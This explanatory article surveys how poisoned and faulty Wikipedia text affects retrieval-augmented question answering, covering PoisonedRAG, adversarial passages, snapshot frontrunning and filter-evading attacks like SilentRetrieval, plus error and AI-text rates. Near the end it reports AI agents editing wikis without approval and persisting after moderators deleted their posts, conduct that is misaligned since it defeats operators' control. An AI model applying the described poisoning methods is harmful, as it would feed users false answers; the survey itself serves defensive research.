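# Poisoned and faulty Wikipedia text in AI question answering

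## How does a question-answering system use Wikipedia, and what is corpus poisoning?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions in two stages. A program first fetches text that looks relevant to the question, and a language model, given that text as input, then writes an answer. The text comes from a stored collection called the corpus, which in much of the research is a copy of Wikipedia. Corpus poisoning means deliberately adding or altering text in the corpus so that the system fetches it and answers wrongly. The system can also fetch text containing ordinary mistakes, typos and outdated statements and pass it to the model.

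Commercial AI products also rely on Wikipedia to answer users' questions, according to Kitson (2026), in *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*, a report of remarks by Jimmy Wales. Visits from AI bots have grown, while human traffic has dropped 8%. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 English queries on politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Wikipedia was the most cited site. It received 15.2% of the citations to the top 25 sites, which together received 23.8% of all citations, so its overall share was about 3.6%. In Google's AI summaries, Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit together supplied 15% of the listed sources, according to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). These figures count links, so they exclude whatever a model learned from Wikipedia during training. They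 also don't show how much any single answer depends on Wikipedia, where one page may be the only source that settles the question.

### From article to answer

*Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) describes DPR, a system for answering questions such as "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" Much later work followed the pattern of both the system and its corpus. To build the corpus, the researchers started with a snapshot, or saved copy, of the whole English Wikipedia from 20 December 2018. Software removed the tables, lists, disambiguation pages and infoboxes (the panels of key facts beside an article) and cut the remaining prose into blocks of 100 words. This produced 21,015,324 passages, each with its article's title attached at the front.

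DPR joins all the text of an article and cuts it every 100 words, regardless of where the sections end. *Dense Hierarchical Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2021) says this can leave "abruptly broken and unnatural passages". That paper cut the same snapshot section by section and got 25,992,490 passages. Karpukhin and colleagues had tried natural paragraphs in early trials but found that fixed lengths gave better answers. With fixed lengths, a claim and its qualification two sentences later can land in different passages, and the system may fetch only one of them.

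Next comes the retriever, the component that picks passages for a given question. A neural network called an encoder turns each passage into a vector, here a list of 768 numbers. A second encoder does the same for the question. The retriever then scores every passage by the dot product of the two vectors: multiply the first number of one by the first number of the other, do the same all the way down the lists, and add up the results. In symbols, with $E_Q$ and $E_P$ for the two encoders,

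$$\text{sim}(q,p) = E_Q(q)^{\top} E_P(p).$$

The encoders learn from examples, each pairing a question with a passage that answers it and several that do not. Training adjusts the encoders until the right passage tends to score highest. This lets DPR match questions to passages by meaning. For example, it can connect "bad guy" with a sentence saying that the actor Sala Baker is best known for playing "the villain Sauron", which a keyword search would have trouble doing. Karpukhin and colleagues tested DPR on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with answers that annotators marked in Wikipedia. For 78.4% of the questions, at least one of DPR's 20 highest-scoring passages contained the answer, compared with 59.1% for BM25, a standard keyword method.

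Nothing in this procedure checks whether a passage is true. A passage's score depends on how closely it resembles text that answered similar questions in training, so a false passage can score as high as a true one.

The passage vectors must also be computed before anyone asks a question. This took about 8.8 hours on eight graphics processors, and building the searchable index took another 8.5 hours. Researchers therefore have good reason to reuse an old corpus, besides wanting comparable results. Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026), in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, still ran their experiments on the same 21,015,324 passages from 2018. Any false sentence in an article on the day of the snapshot is still in that corpus, even if Wikipedia's editors quickly removed it from the live site.

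The retriever hands over only the k highest-scoring passages, the top-k. Karpukhin and colleagues used up to 100, and Dekel and colleagues used 5 and 10. These go to the reader, the model that produces the answer. DPR's own reader could only copy a stretch of words out of one passage. The name "retrieval-augmented generation" comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, who put a language model in that place and let it write freely. In one version of their system, the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is a weighted sum over the retrieved passages $z$:

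$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z \mid x)\; p_\theta(y \mid x, z).$$

The first factor comes from the retriever's score for the passage, and the second is the probability that the language model writes $y$ after reading that passage. A high score therefore helps a false passage get into the top-k and gives it more weight there. The now-standard arrangement, as Dekel and colleagues describe it, is simpler. The system pastes all the retrieved passages one after another into the model's prompt. The score then determines which passages are included, and the model has to resolve any disagreement among them.

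### One added passage, in numbers

This example uses vectors of two numbers instead of 768, and all its figures are invented. The first number measures how much a text concerns *The Lord of the Rings*, and the second measures how much it concerns villains. The numbers in real vectors have no such readable labels. The question's vector is (2, 3), and the reader receives the top two passages.

| Passage | Vector | Score | Rank before | Rank after |
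|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: describes Sauron as the villain | (3, 4) | 6 + 12 = 18 | 1 | 2 |
| B: names the actor who played Sauron | (3, 3) | 6 + 9 = 15 | 2 | 3 |
| C: lists filming locations | (4, 1) | 8 + 3 = 11 | 3 | 4 |
| D: added; names the wrong character as the villain | (3, 5) | 6 + 15 = 21 | absent | 1 |

Before D is added, the reader gets A and B, both true. Afterwards it gets D and A, which contradict each other, and no longer gets B, although nobody edited it. A second false passage at (4, 4) would score 20 and push out A as well. The reader would then get only false passages about the villain, while A and B would remain in the corpus, ranked third and fourth.

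The size of the corpus offers less protection than one might expect, because an added passage only has to beat the handful that score well on this one question. Nearly all of the 21 million others are about something else. A larger k would keep A and B in the prompt, but it would also make the prompt longer, with more irrelevant text and room for more false passages.

### What counts as poisoning

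Dekel and colleagues define corpus poisoning by the attacker's aim of steering the system towards a chosen answer. Noise means faults that nobody planted to mislead, such as typos, mistakes, outdated statements and damage from the extraction software. Motive doesn't affect the retriever's scoring, so Passage D scores 21 whether a vandal or a confused volunteer wrote it. Motive does affect how likely the text is to mislead the system, because an attacker can pick a question, write text to match it and add several passages that back one another up. An honest mistake isn't placed to target a question, and it often sits among correct passages on the same subject. The success rate of a deliberate attack is therefore a poor estimate of how often ordinary mistakes mislead a system.

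Faults can also be divided into surface errors, which leave the stated fact unchanged, such as "villian" for "villain", and factual errors, which change it, such as crediting the part of Sauron to the wrong actor. The classification depends on an error's effect rather than its cause, so a typo that swaps two digits in a year is a factual error. A surface error can still, in principle, shift a passage's score, because the encoders compute their vectors from the text as it is spelled.

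Poisoning a retrieval corpus differs from poisoning training data, but the two are easy to confuse with Wikipedia because it serves as both. Developers train language models extensively on its openly licensed text, according to Digital Watch's *Wikipedia in the AI era highlights essential human oversight*. False text in training data changes the model's parameters, and deleting the text afterwards does not undo the change. False text in a retrieval corpus leaves the model unchanged. It affects answers only when the retriever fetches it, and it stops affecting them once someone removes the passage from the index. Even a short-lived malicious edit could end up in either place if a snapshot captures it, depending on how people use the snapshot.

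Corpus poisoning, as the term is used here, differs from prompt injection, in which an attacker plants hidden instructions for the model to give a certain output. The poisoned text contains no instructions, only a false statement that the model takes as evidence. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), whose *PoisonedRAG* attack uses false statements, point out that detectors catch injected instructions at a very high rate with few false alarms. They add that an injected instruction has no effect in a RAG system unless the retriever fetches it. A filter that looks for instructions would miss a sentence that simply gives the wrong birthplace.

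### What the model already knows

A language model also learns many facts in training, which it can state without retrieving anything. Researchers call this parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters. Lewis and colleagues measured its contribution on Natural Questions. When none of the retrieved passages contained the right answer, their system still answered 11.8% of the questions correctly, while a model that could only copy from the passages would have scored zero.

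A system can combine retrieved text with the language model's internal knowledge in a single sentence. When the system built by Lewis and colleagues wrote the title *The Sun Also Rises*, a passage mentioning the novel strongly influenced the start of the title but hardly affected the rest. The language model on its own also completed the title correctly when given the first words. So a passage that agrees with an answer may not have supplied all of it. In Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit of commercial products, 8.8% of responses overall and 11.6% of responses to health questions cited no source. They take this as a sign that the products sometimes answer from internal knowledge alone.

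When the reader's memory and a retrieved passage disagree, always favouring the same one doesn't work. A reader that always used its memory would gain nothing from retrieval and would keep repeating facts that had changed since its training. A reader that always used the passages would let anyone who can get text into the corpus decide the answer. Lewis and colleagues presented it as an advantage that developers can update what a RAG system knows by swapping its corpus, without retraining. It is an advantage, but it also makes poisoning possible, because a system that accepts true corrections from its corpus is also open to false ones unless it has some other way to tell them apart. How well a particular model does this depends partly on what it remembers. A false passage about a famous film conflicts with strong parametric knowledge, while one about an obscure village council may conflict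 with nothing the model remembers.

### How researchers score attacks and errors

The oldest measure in this literature is exact match, which counts an answer as right only if it equals the reference answer word for word. Researchers first apply what Karpukhin and colleagues call "minor normalization", so that trivial differences of form do not count. Exact match suits systems that reply with a name or a date, but a modern chatbot that gives the right answer in a full sentence would fail it. Many recent papers therefore use a looser test. Dekel and colleagues, for example, count an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer.

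Attack success rate (ASR) is usually the share of targeted questions to which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer. Zou and colleagues define it this way. If an attacker targets 100 questions and the system returns the planted answer to 40 of them, the ASR is 40%. Some of the other 60 answers may also be wrong, in ways the attacker never planned. ASR doesn't count these, so a paper that reports only ASR can understate the damage. Dekel and colleagues apply the looser test to both ASR and accuracy, so a hedging answer that names both the true candidate and the false one would count as a success on both measures.

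Noise, such as typos and honest mistakes, has no attacker-chosen answer, so ASR does not apply. Studies of noise instead report how far accuracy falls compared with a clean corpus. The clean figure matters because these systems make many errors even when the corpus is clean. With an unaltered Wikipedia, DPR's full system matched the reference answer on only 41.5% of Natural Questions, and the best version of Lewis and colleagues' system on 44.5%.

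An ASR also depends on where the experiment begins. In the setting Dekel and colleagues call in-corpus, the attacker adds passages to the corpus, and the retriever may or may not select them. In the in-set setting, the experimenters place the false passage directly among the retrieved ones, which isolates the reader's behaviour. An in-set ASR of 40% would mean that the attack succeeds in 40% of cases where the false passage has already been retrieved. The rate could be much lower for an attacker whose passage must first be retrieved.

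Finally, attacks differ in what the attacker can see. A white-box attack uses the internal parameters of the target system, and a black-box attack does not. Zou and colleagues apply this distinction only to the retriever. Their white-box attacker has the retriever's parameters and can calculate how a candidate passage will score, while their black-box attacker has no parameters and cannot send the retriever test queries. Neither attacker can read the corpus or query the language model. White-box access is often realistic because many systems use retrievers that anyone can download. Zou and colleagues give the example of ChatRTX, a RAG program from the chip maker NVIDIA, whose default retriever is public.

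## How do false or faulty passages get into a Wikipedia corpus?

A false sentence gets into a Wikipedia corpus when someone copies an article that contains it. The amount of bad text in a corpus therefore depends on how often such text enters Wikipedia and how long it stays before an editor removes it.

### Short-lived edits in permanent copies

Almost anyone can edit Wikipedia, and volunteers revert (undo) bad edits. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether reverting protects people who download Wikipedia as well as people who read it. They were concerned with training AI models, but builders of retrieval corpora start from the same files. Wikipedia doesn't allow programs to scrape the live site and instead publishes regular snapshots of the whole encyclopaedia. If a malicious edit is in an article when the snapshot records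 it, the snapshot keeps the edit, even if a volunteer reverts it ten minutes later.

Someone who vandalised articles at random times would rarely hit that moment. Carlini and colleagues showed that the snapshots followed a regular enough pattern for an outsider to estimate when a given article would be copied, so an attacker could time an edit accordingly. They call this attack frontrunning.

To measure how quickly volunteers undo edits, researchers searched the English Wikipedia edits made from January 2021 to June 2022 for the phrases editors usually leave in their comments when they revert a change. Half of the reversions came within about five minutes of the original edit, about 32% took more than an hour, and 90% came within a day. The average was 2.5 hours because a minority took very long. The count includes reversions of every kind, even those from ordinary disagreements between editors,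 so it only roughly indicates how fast volunteers catch lies. It also leaves out bad edits that nobody has reverted yet.

Carlini and colleagues combined the two measurements and estimated that, without other defences, an attacker could have got a malicious edit into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. This is much lower than 32% because they were cautious. They could only narrow the snapshot time for each article to a range, so they counted an edit as successful only if it would have stayed in place for that whole range.

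The 6.5% figure estimates the share of Wikipedia articles an attacker could poison. It doesn't measure how much planted text Wikipedia contains or show that anyone has tried this. The researchers worked only from public records and made no edits, because they thought it unethical to damage the encyclopaedia for a study. Their calculation leaves out Wikipedia's limits on how fast people can edit and its bans on addresses used for abuse, which they say would probably stop an attacker from reaching 6.5% of all articles.

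But an attacker who wants to change the answer to one question needs to alter only one or a few articles, and a rate limit does little to prevent that. For such an attacker, 6.5% is better read as the average chance that one attempt on one article works. The calculation allows only one attempt per article, so an attacker who kept trying could have a higher chance of success. Zou and colleagues later cited the figure as evidence that attackers can get false text into a Wikipedia corpus.

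Carlini and colleagues repeated the analysis for 35 other language editions and estimated that 22 of them (63%) were easier to poison than English. The estimated share of articles that could be poisoned ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, which makes the timing more predictable. In some small editions, however, such as Slovak and Slovenian, edits are so infrequent that the researchers could not determine the snapshot times precisely, so their cautious method gives a very low estimate regardless of the real risk. Language models for these languages also tend to depend more on Wikipedia than English ones do.

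The paper proposes two remedies. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, could copy the articles in random order, so that an attacker would have to keep the false text in place throughout the snapshot. If review takes 2.5 hours on average and the snapshot takes 24 hours, this would protect about 1 − 2.5/24, or roughly 90%, of articles. Alternatively, Wikimedia could hold each snapshot back for a day and apply any reversions that trusted editors made in the meantime. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Neither remedy works against text that no editor recognises as false, and both are weaker for articles that few people watch. They also don't correct snapshots that people have already downloaded.

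Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. Carlini and colleagues report no resulting change to the snapshots, but say the maintainers of six image datasets with a different weakness adopted their recommended fix. It is unclear whether Wikimedia has changed its procedure since.

### Errors that nobody notices

Frontrunning attracts attention because it turns a brief edit into a lasting one. For faults in general, however, brief edits hardly matter. Suppose that 1,000 bad edits arrive every day, that 990 of them last five minutes, and that the other 10 last a year. (These numbers are invented.) At any given moment the site then contains, on average,

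$$990 \times \frac{5}{1440} \approx 3.4$$

of the short-lived edits, since a day has 1,440 minutes, and

$$10 \times 365 = 3{,}650$$

of the long-lived ones. The slow 1% of bad edits would supply over 99.9% of the bad text in a snapshot. Volunteers could revert almost everything within minutes, and a corpus would still contain thousands of errors, nearly all of a kind that had already got past them.

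In *Disinformation on the Web*, Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016) studied hoax articles on Wikipedia, which describe people, things or events that do not exist. Editors caught most of them quickly, but a few survived for a long time and picked up links from across the web. When asked to tell hoaxes from genuine articles, people did badly. A classifier that used information such as how well the rest of Wikipedia linked to the article did much better.

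Until recently, much of the text written to fool retrieval systems would have looked odd to Wikipedia's editors. An earlier attack by Zhong and colleagues swaps words in a passage purely to raise its retrieval score, regardless of how the result reads. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) describes an attack meant to produce natural-sounding text. It starts from a real passage on the topic, adjusts the wording to suit the retriever while rejecting changes that read unnaturally, and uses a language model to work in the false claim.

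Qian tested the attack with one false passage per question in a corpus of 361,000 passages. The false passage reached the top ten for 84.6% of Natural Questions queries, and the system endorsed the planted answer for 57.5%. GPT-4 judged whether each answer endorsed the claim, so the second figure is not an ordinary attack success rate. In a sampled test built from 21 million passages, the top-ten rate was 74.2%. The attacker had full access to the retriever's parameters in these tests, and the reader in the main test was Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023. Qian also assumed that the attacker could get the passage into the corpus.

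To test that assumption, Qian formatted 150 false passages as Wikipedia paragraphs, 50 from each of three attacks. Three volunteers with Wikipedia editing experience judged whether each passage would survive a typical "new page patrol", in which volunteers check newly created articles. The table compares their judgements with the results of two automatic filters from the same paper. One filter measures perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and so catches garbled wording. The other uses GPT-4 to pick out suspicious passages.

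| Attack | Volunteers: likely to survive | Caught by perplexity filter | Caught by GPT-4 filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | 12% | 94.2% | 89.3% |
| PoisonedRAG | 34% | 78.6% | 71.4% |
| SilentRetrieval | 78% | 8.7% | 14.2% |

The ranking is believable, since the volunteers and both filters agree on it. Text that reads well arouses less suspicion. The 78% figure is weak evidence about what would happen on Wikipedia. With only 50 passages per attack, sampling error alone means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 87%, and three volunteers may not resemble the people who patrol new pages. None of the 150 passages was genuine, so the test can't show how often these volunteers would have rejected real Wikipedia text.

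The bigger problem is that the volunteers could not see who made an edit, what else that account had done or how the text fit the page around it, all of which a real patroller can check. Other editors may also return to a real edit later. Qian lists most of these gaps and treats the result as evidence of how plausible the passages look, not of how often an attacker would succeed. In a separate evaluation of 600 documents, people flagged 14.7% of the SilentRetrieval texts and 7.3% of the harmless ones. The difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.064), but it gives no reason to think the attack's output is indistinguishable from normal text.

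### Contradictions, typos and damaged text

Plenty of false text gets into Wikipedia without anyone meaning to mislead. People copy a date wrongly, or update one article and not another. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) measured how often such errors leave contradictory statements in Wikipedia. They drew 700 single facts at random from the articles in the English snapshot of 1 November 2024. CLAIRE, a program that combines search with a language model, then looked for conflicting text anywhere in Wikipedia. It flagged 44 of the facts, and the researchers confirmed 23 of those by hand.

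The contradiction rate was 3.3%, with a 99% confidence interval of 1.6% to 5.0%. The researchers estimate that this amounts to between 37.6 million and 121.9 million inconsistent facts across English Wikipedia. They call this a lower bound because CLAIRE can miss some contradictions.

The 3.3% figure measures how many facts are contradicted elsewhere in the corpus, so the true share of false facts could be higher or lower. If one article dates a battle to 1642 and another to 1643, both statements count as contradicted, though one may well be right. An error that appears in only one article, with nothing elsewhere to contradict it, does not count.

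Wikipedia articles can contradict each other. The French nobleman François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the duchy of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table in another Wikipedia article dated the title 23 years earlier, about when he was born. A system that retrieved the table could give the wrong year. The DPR corpus leaves out tables, so this error would not have entered it. If a table were right and the prose wrong, however, leaving out tables would remove the correct information.

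Semnani and colleagues also collected a larger set of 331 confirmed contradictions from about 50,000 articles that Wikipedia's volunteers treat as especially important. Numbers accounted for 54.7% of the contradictions. Numbers that differed by exactly one, often years in history articles, made up 23.0% of the whole set. Another 10.6% came from different definitions of a term, where neither article need be wrong. By subject, history had the highest rate of contradictions at 17.7%, compared with 5.6% for mathematics. The ranking of subjects is more useful than the rates themselves, since even the rate for mathematics is above the overall 3.3%.

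A year that is off by one is hard for an editor to catch from that article alone, because the sentence is fluent and the year is plausible. When eight experienced editors looked for contradictions in articles known to contain several, they found 64.7% more per hour with CLAIRE than with search engines and chatbots. Software alone is not yet good at finding contradictions. The best automatic system scored 75.1% on a measure where guessing scores 50% and perfectly separating contradicted facts from consistent ones scores 100%.

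These contradictions also affect researchers' tests. Semnani and colleagues found that for 4.0% of the questions in AmbigQA, a question set meant to have unambiguous answers, another part of Wikipedia contradicts the reference answer. A system can therefore be marked wrong for an answer that a Wikipedia article supports. This limits how precisely researchers can interpret small drops in accuracy after adding errors to the corpus.

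The 3.3% figure doesn't cover typos or extraction errors. Extraction errors arise when a program converts an article's source, which mixes text with markup, into plain text. Some of what a visitor sees, such as a distance converted from miles to kilometres, comes from the markup, so a program that discards the markup can leave a gap where the number was. Editors can't fix these errors on Wikipedia because the live article doesn't contain them. Only the people who built the corpus are in a position to find them, and everyone who reuses their files gets the same errors.

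### Text written by AI

*The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) estimated that 4.36% of new English articles contained substantial AI-generated text. The researchers ran two AI-writing detectors, GPTZero and Binoculars, on 2,909 articles created in August 2024. They set both to flag at most about 1% of articles from before March 2022, when few people were writing with AI. GPTZero flagged 5.36% of the new articles, and subtracting the 1% of expected false alarms gave the 4.36% estimate. Binoculars flagged about 3.3%. These figures cover only new articles, though people often say that AI wrote about 5% of all Wikipedia.

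The 5% covers only one month's new articles, not the millions of older articles or the AI text that people have added to them. It is probably too low even for new articles, because detectors miss some AI text. In *TSM-BENCH*, Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2026) tested 12 detectors on the kinds of text that Wikipedia editors produce with AI, such as a summary of an existing article or a neutral rewrite of a biased sentence. Average accuracy was 10% to 40% lower than on earlier tests, which had mostly used whole articles written from a one-line request. They conclude that most detectors are too unreliable for automatic use on sites like Wikipedia.

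AI-written text is not always false. Brooks and colleagues examined the 45 articles that both detectors had flagged. Some had good citations and seemed to come from people who knew their subject and used AI to help write about it. Eight were advertisements, including one for an estate in the United Kingdom that supposedly had notable former residents. A moderator deleted that article, noting that its references were dead or irrelevant and that the house was for sale. Another eight pushed a political view. One user changed the outcome of an Albanian conflict from "Mixed Results" to "Victory" and then created a new article about the conflict, which both detectors flagged. Wikipedia's community later removed the user's flagged pages and banned the account. Most of the 45 articles already carried a warning from a moderator or a bot when the researchers examined them.

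A subtler problem is text that cites real, relevant-looking sources that do not contain its claims. Wiki Education, which brings in about 19% of all new active editors on English Wikipedia, ran those editors' contributions through an AI-text detector called Pangram and checked the flagged articles against their sources (*Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, 2026). More than two-thirds of the flagged articles had this problem, and in most of the flagged articles it affected nearly every cited sentence.

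A claim that fails this check may still be true, but nobody can tell from the citation. A RAG system can hardly detect the fault, because a corpus like DPR's contains the sentence but not the source behind it. A human editor can open the source, but Wiki Education's staff still spent far more time cleaning up these articles than the contributors had probably spent creating them.

English Wikipedia's editors adopted a guideline in March 2026 that bans adding text from AI chatbots, according to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026). It still permits AI-assisted translation and minor copyediting. Among students in Wiki Education's programme, the share of added content that the AI detector Pangram flagged peaked in spring 2025 and fell to just above 10% after staff began sending warnings. Most of the flagged text was in drafts and exercises rather than articles. Students with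 staff checking their work are not typical editors, so the 10% figure is weak evidence about Wikipedia as a whole.

404 Media reported that AI translations were adding false statements to Wikipedia articles, and that editors chose to restrict the translators responsible rather than ban AI translation. Under the new rule, a translator working with the organisation OKA can be blocked after receiving four valid warnings within six months for text that fails verification. An AI-written or mistranslated article can also spread when someone translates it into another language.

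Some Wikipedia editions have long contained automatically generated text. According to *Machines in the Margins* (2025), more than half of the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions were generated automatically, and one user generated over a million articles of disputed quality in the Egyptian Arabic edition. Wikipedia's first bot wrote articles from US census results. Such programs fill in a fixed template from a table, so they can repeat one mistake across thousands of pages, but they don't invent plausible claims and attach sources to them.

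How much of this matters for a corpus depends on its date. A 2018 snapshot contains no chatbot text, but it keeps the errors that hadn't been corrected by then. A 2025 snapshot has more recent facts but predates the English ban. Systems that search the wider web encounter much more AI text than any of these Wikipedia figures suggest. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026, including text that AI had only edited. An attacker on the open web can also bypass Wikipedia's editors, for example by posting on a forum.

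### Edits by AI agents

AI systems can now edit wikis by themselves. On 5 October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation said that it had found unapproved edits to its wikis by AI agents that it believes OpenAI operated. According to the statement, quoted at length in Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), none of the edits was on a page that general readers see, and almost all were tests in sandboxes, the areas where people can practise editing. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reported less specifically that the agents had attempted to edit Wikipedia pages, which can give the wrong idea.

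A few edits changed the settings of a citation tool. The foundation believes these were potentially malicious attempts to fetch data from other sites through the tool. Wikipedia allows bots if their operators disclose them and the community approves, but nobody had asked for approval in this case. The foundation found no evidence that the agents had compromised its systems or data.

The incident shows that agents can edit a wiki without its operators' approval, and that tracing the activity afterwards takes effort. It was not corpus poisoning, since the investigation found no false statements planted in articles by the agents, and a corpus built from articles would leave out sandbox pages anyway. But the foundation said that agents might in future "make misleading edits at scale", which its volunteers would have to find and undo.

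Agents from OpenAI made more than 15,000 edits to a smaller wiki, a largely dormant German-language site about programming called DseWiki, over roughly two months, according to a researchers' report covered by Fortune (2026). They used its pages as a message board and tried to carry on after moderators began deleting their posts. A system that copied DseWiki during those months could have picked up their messages along with the articles, even though the agents weren't trying to mislead anyone about programming.

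## How does an injected passage change the answer?

An injected passage changes an answer only if the retriever selects it and the reader model then bases its answer on it. *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) covers only the retriever. The researchers built passages that retrievers would select for questions the attacker had never seen, whether or not the text made sense.

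They started with an ordinary passage, 50 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and replaced tokens over 5,000 rounds. Each replacement aimed to raise the passage's average score on a set $Q$ of training questions. In the notation used earlier for DPR, the average score of a passage $a$ is

$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} E_Q(q)^{\top} E_P(a) = \bar{v}^{\top} E_P(a),$$

where $\bar{v}$ is the average of the question vectors. Raising this score means pushing the passage's vector towards whatever the questions have in common. New questions share some of that, so the passage can score well on them too. To make several passages, the researchers sorted the questions into groups with similar vectors and built one passage for each group.

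The results depended heavily on the retriever. For Contriever, which learns from raw text rather than from pairs of questions and answers, a single string reached the top 20 for 84.2% of unseen Natural Questions queries, and with ten strings the figure was 98.1%. For DPR, the figure was only 18.8% even with 50 strings. With 500 strings, it was at least 50% for all five main retrievers tested. Strings built from Natural Questions for Contriever also worked on 94.1% of the questions in a financial dataset. But they almost never worked on a different retriever and had no effect on the keyword method BM25, so an attacker needs the parameters of the retriever in use.

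These percentages are retrieval rates, not attack success rates. The strings are close to gibberish, so they can push useful passages out of the top 20 but contain no answer themselves. Zhong and colleagues also tried fixing a conspiracy claim about chemtrails at the start of each string and optimising only the rest. The retrieval rate on Contriever fell to 11.7% with one string and 59.6% with ten. They did not test whether a language model would repeat the claim.

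### PoisonedRAG's two conditions

Zou and colleagues designed the PoisonedRAG attack to control the system's answer. The attacker picks some questions, chooses a false answer to each, and adds a few passages per question to the corpus. The attacker cannot read the corpus or query the model that answers the questions.

Suppose there are $M$ target questions $q_1, \dots, q_M$ with false answers $r_1, \dots, r_M$. Let $C$ be the original corpus and $\Gamma$ the set of added passages. The attacker wants to solve

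$$\max_{\Gamma}\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{LLM}\big(q_i,\ \text{top-}k(q_i;\, C \cup \Gamma)\big) = r_i\big].$$

The term inside the sum is 1 when the reader, given the top-k passages from the enlarged corpus, returns the false answer, and 0 otherwise. The quantity to maximise is simply the attack success rate. The attacker can't calculate it without access to the corpus and the reader, so the researchers replaced it with two conditions that each passage should meet:

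- **Retrieval condition:** the passage is among the top-k for its target question.
- **Generation condition:** the reader gives the false answer when this passage is the only text it receives.

The generation condition requires that an injected passage, on its own, lead the reader model to give the attacker's answer. The attacker wants the same result when the model also receives true passages. Meeting the condition makes that more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

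The two conditions can conflict. A copy of the question matches the question perfectly but contains no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore built each passage from two parts. The first is a false statement of about 30 words, which GPT-4 wrote and the researchers tested on a model to check that it produces the false answer. Getting a statement that worked took an average of 1.6 tries on Natural Questions. The second part is text meant to get the passage retrieved. In the black-box version, this text is the target question itself, while in the white-box version, software adjusts the wording to raise the score the retriever gives the passage.

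The main experiment used 100 closed questions, each with one short factual answer. The researchers injected five passages per question into a corpus of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages, and Contriever passed the top five to the reader, Google's PaLM 2. Before the attack, the system answered 70% of the questions correctly. The table compares the black-box attack with its separate parts and with the strings of Zhong and colleagues. It also covers HotpotQA, a Wikipedia-based set of questions that require combining several facts. "Places" is the share of the five retrieved passages that the attacker planted.

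| Injected text | Natural Questions: places | Natural Questions: ASR | HotpotQA: places | HotpotQA: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% | 100% | 6% |
| Optimised strings | 99% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| The false statement alone | 48% | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| The question and the false statement | 96% | 97% | 100% | 99% |

On Natural Questions, both conditions matter. The question alone and the optimised strings took nearly all five places but almost never produced the false answer. The false statement alone took an average of 2.4 places and produced the false answer 69% of the time. Adding the question to the false statement brought in nearly all the planted passages and raised that rate to 97%.

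On HotpotQA, by contrast, the false statements reached the top five almost every time without the bait. This may be because HotpotQA questions name several specific people or things, which a text answering them will naturally mention. An ordinary false sentence on the right subject still has to meet the retrieval condition, but it can do so without bait, and so could an honest mistake.

Zou and colleagues then repeated the test on DPR's corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages. The black-box attack succeeded on 95% of the Natural Questions targets, and the white-box attack on 97%. The corpus was nearly eight times larger than the previous one, but the black-box rate fell by only two points.

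In a test of 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, the system retrieved the black-box passages for 0.3% of the questions, and none of the answers changed. Someone checking the system with random questions would probably not notice the attack.

The researchers counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the reader's response. They then checked the responses by hand, which lowered the black-box attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 97% to 92% with GPT-4 as the reader. The error is small and doesn't change the overall result. The automatic test had counted as a success one response in which GPT-4 said that John Williams wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* "in an alternate universe" and then named the real composer, Andrew Lloyd Webber.

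### What the 97% depends on

The attacker injected five passages and the reader received five, so in most cases the reader saw no genuine passage at all. It had to choose between five texts that agreed with one another and its own parametric knowledge, under instructions to answer from the texts. A high success rate is unsurprising under those conditions. Zou and colleagues also varied the number of planted passages among the five, with these results for the black-box attack on Natural Questions:

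| Planted passages out of five | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |

The 48% is a better guide than the 97% to what one false passage can do once the retriever has selected it. It may be so high, despite the four genuine passages alongside the false one, because a genuine passage doesn't always contain the answer. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to judge the top five passages that an unpoisoned system retrieved for each of 50 Natural Questions queries. For most queries, fewer than three of the five were relevant. A lone false passage may therefore face only one or two that contradict it.

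Models sometimes answer correctly despite an injected passage. GPT-4 named William Chatterton Dix as the writer of the carol "What Child Is This?" after receiving a genuine passage that credited him and a planted one that credited John Newton. Some other attacks failed because the model that wrote the false statement had included the correct answer in it, and the answering model picked that out.

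Giving the reader more passages also helps, but with 50 passages, only five of them planted, the black-box attack still succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA questions. When an agent could search several times before answering, the attack succeeded on 72% of questions from Natural Questions, 58% from HotpotQA and 52% from MS MARCO, a set of questions about web pages.

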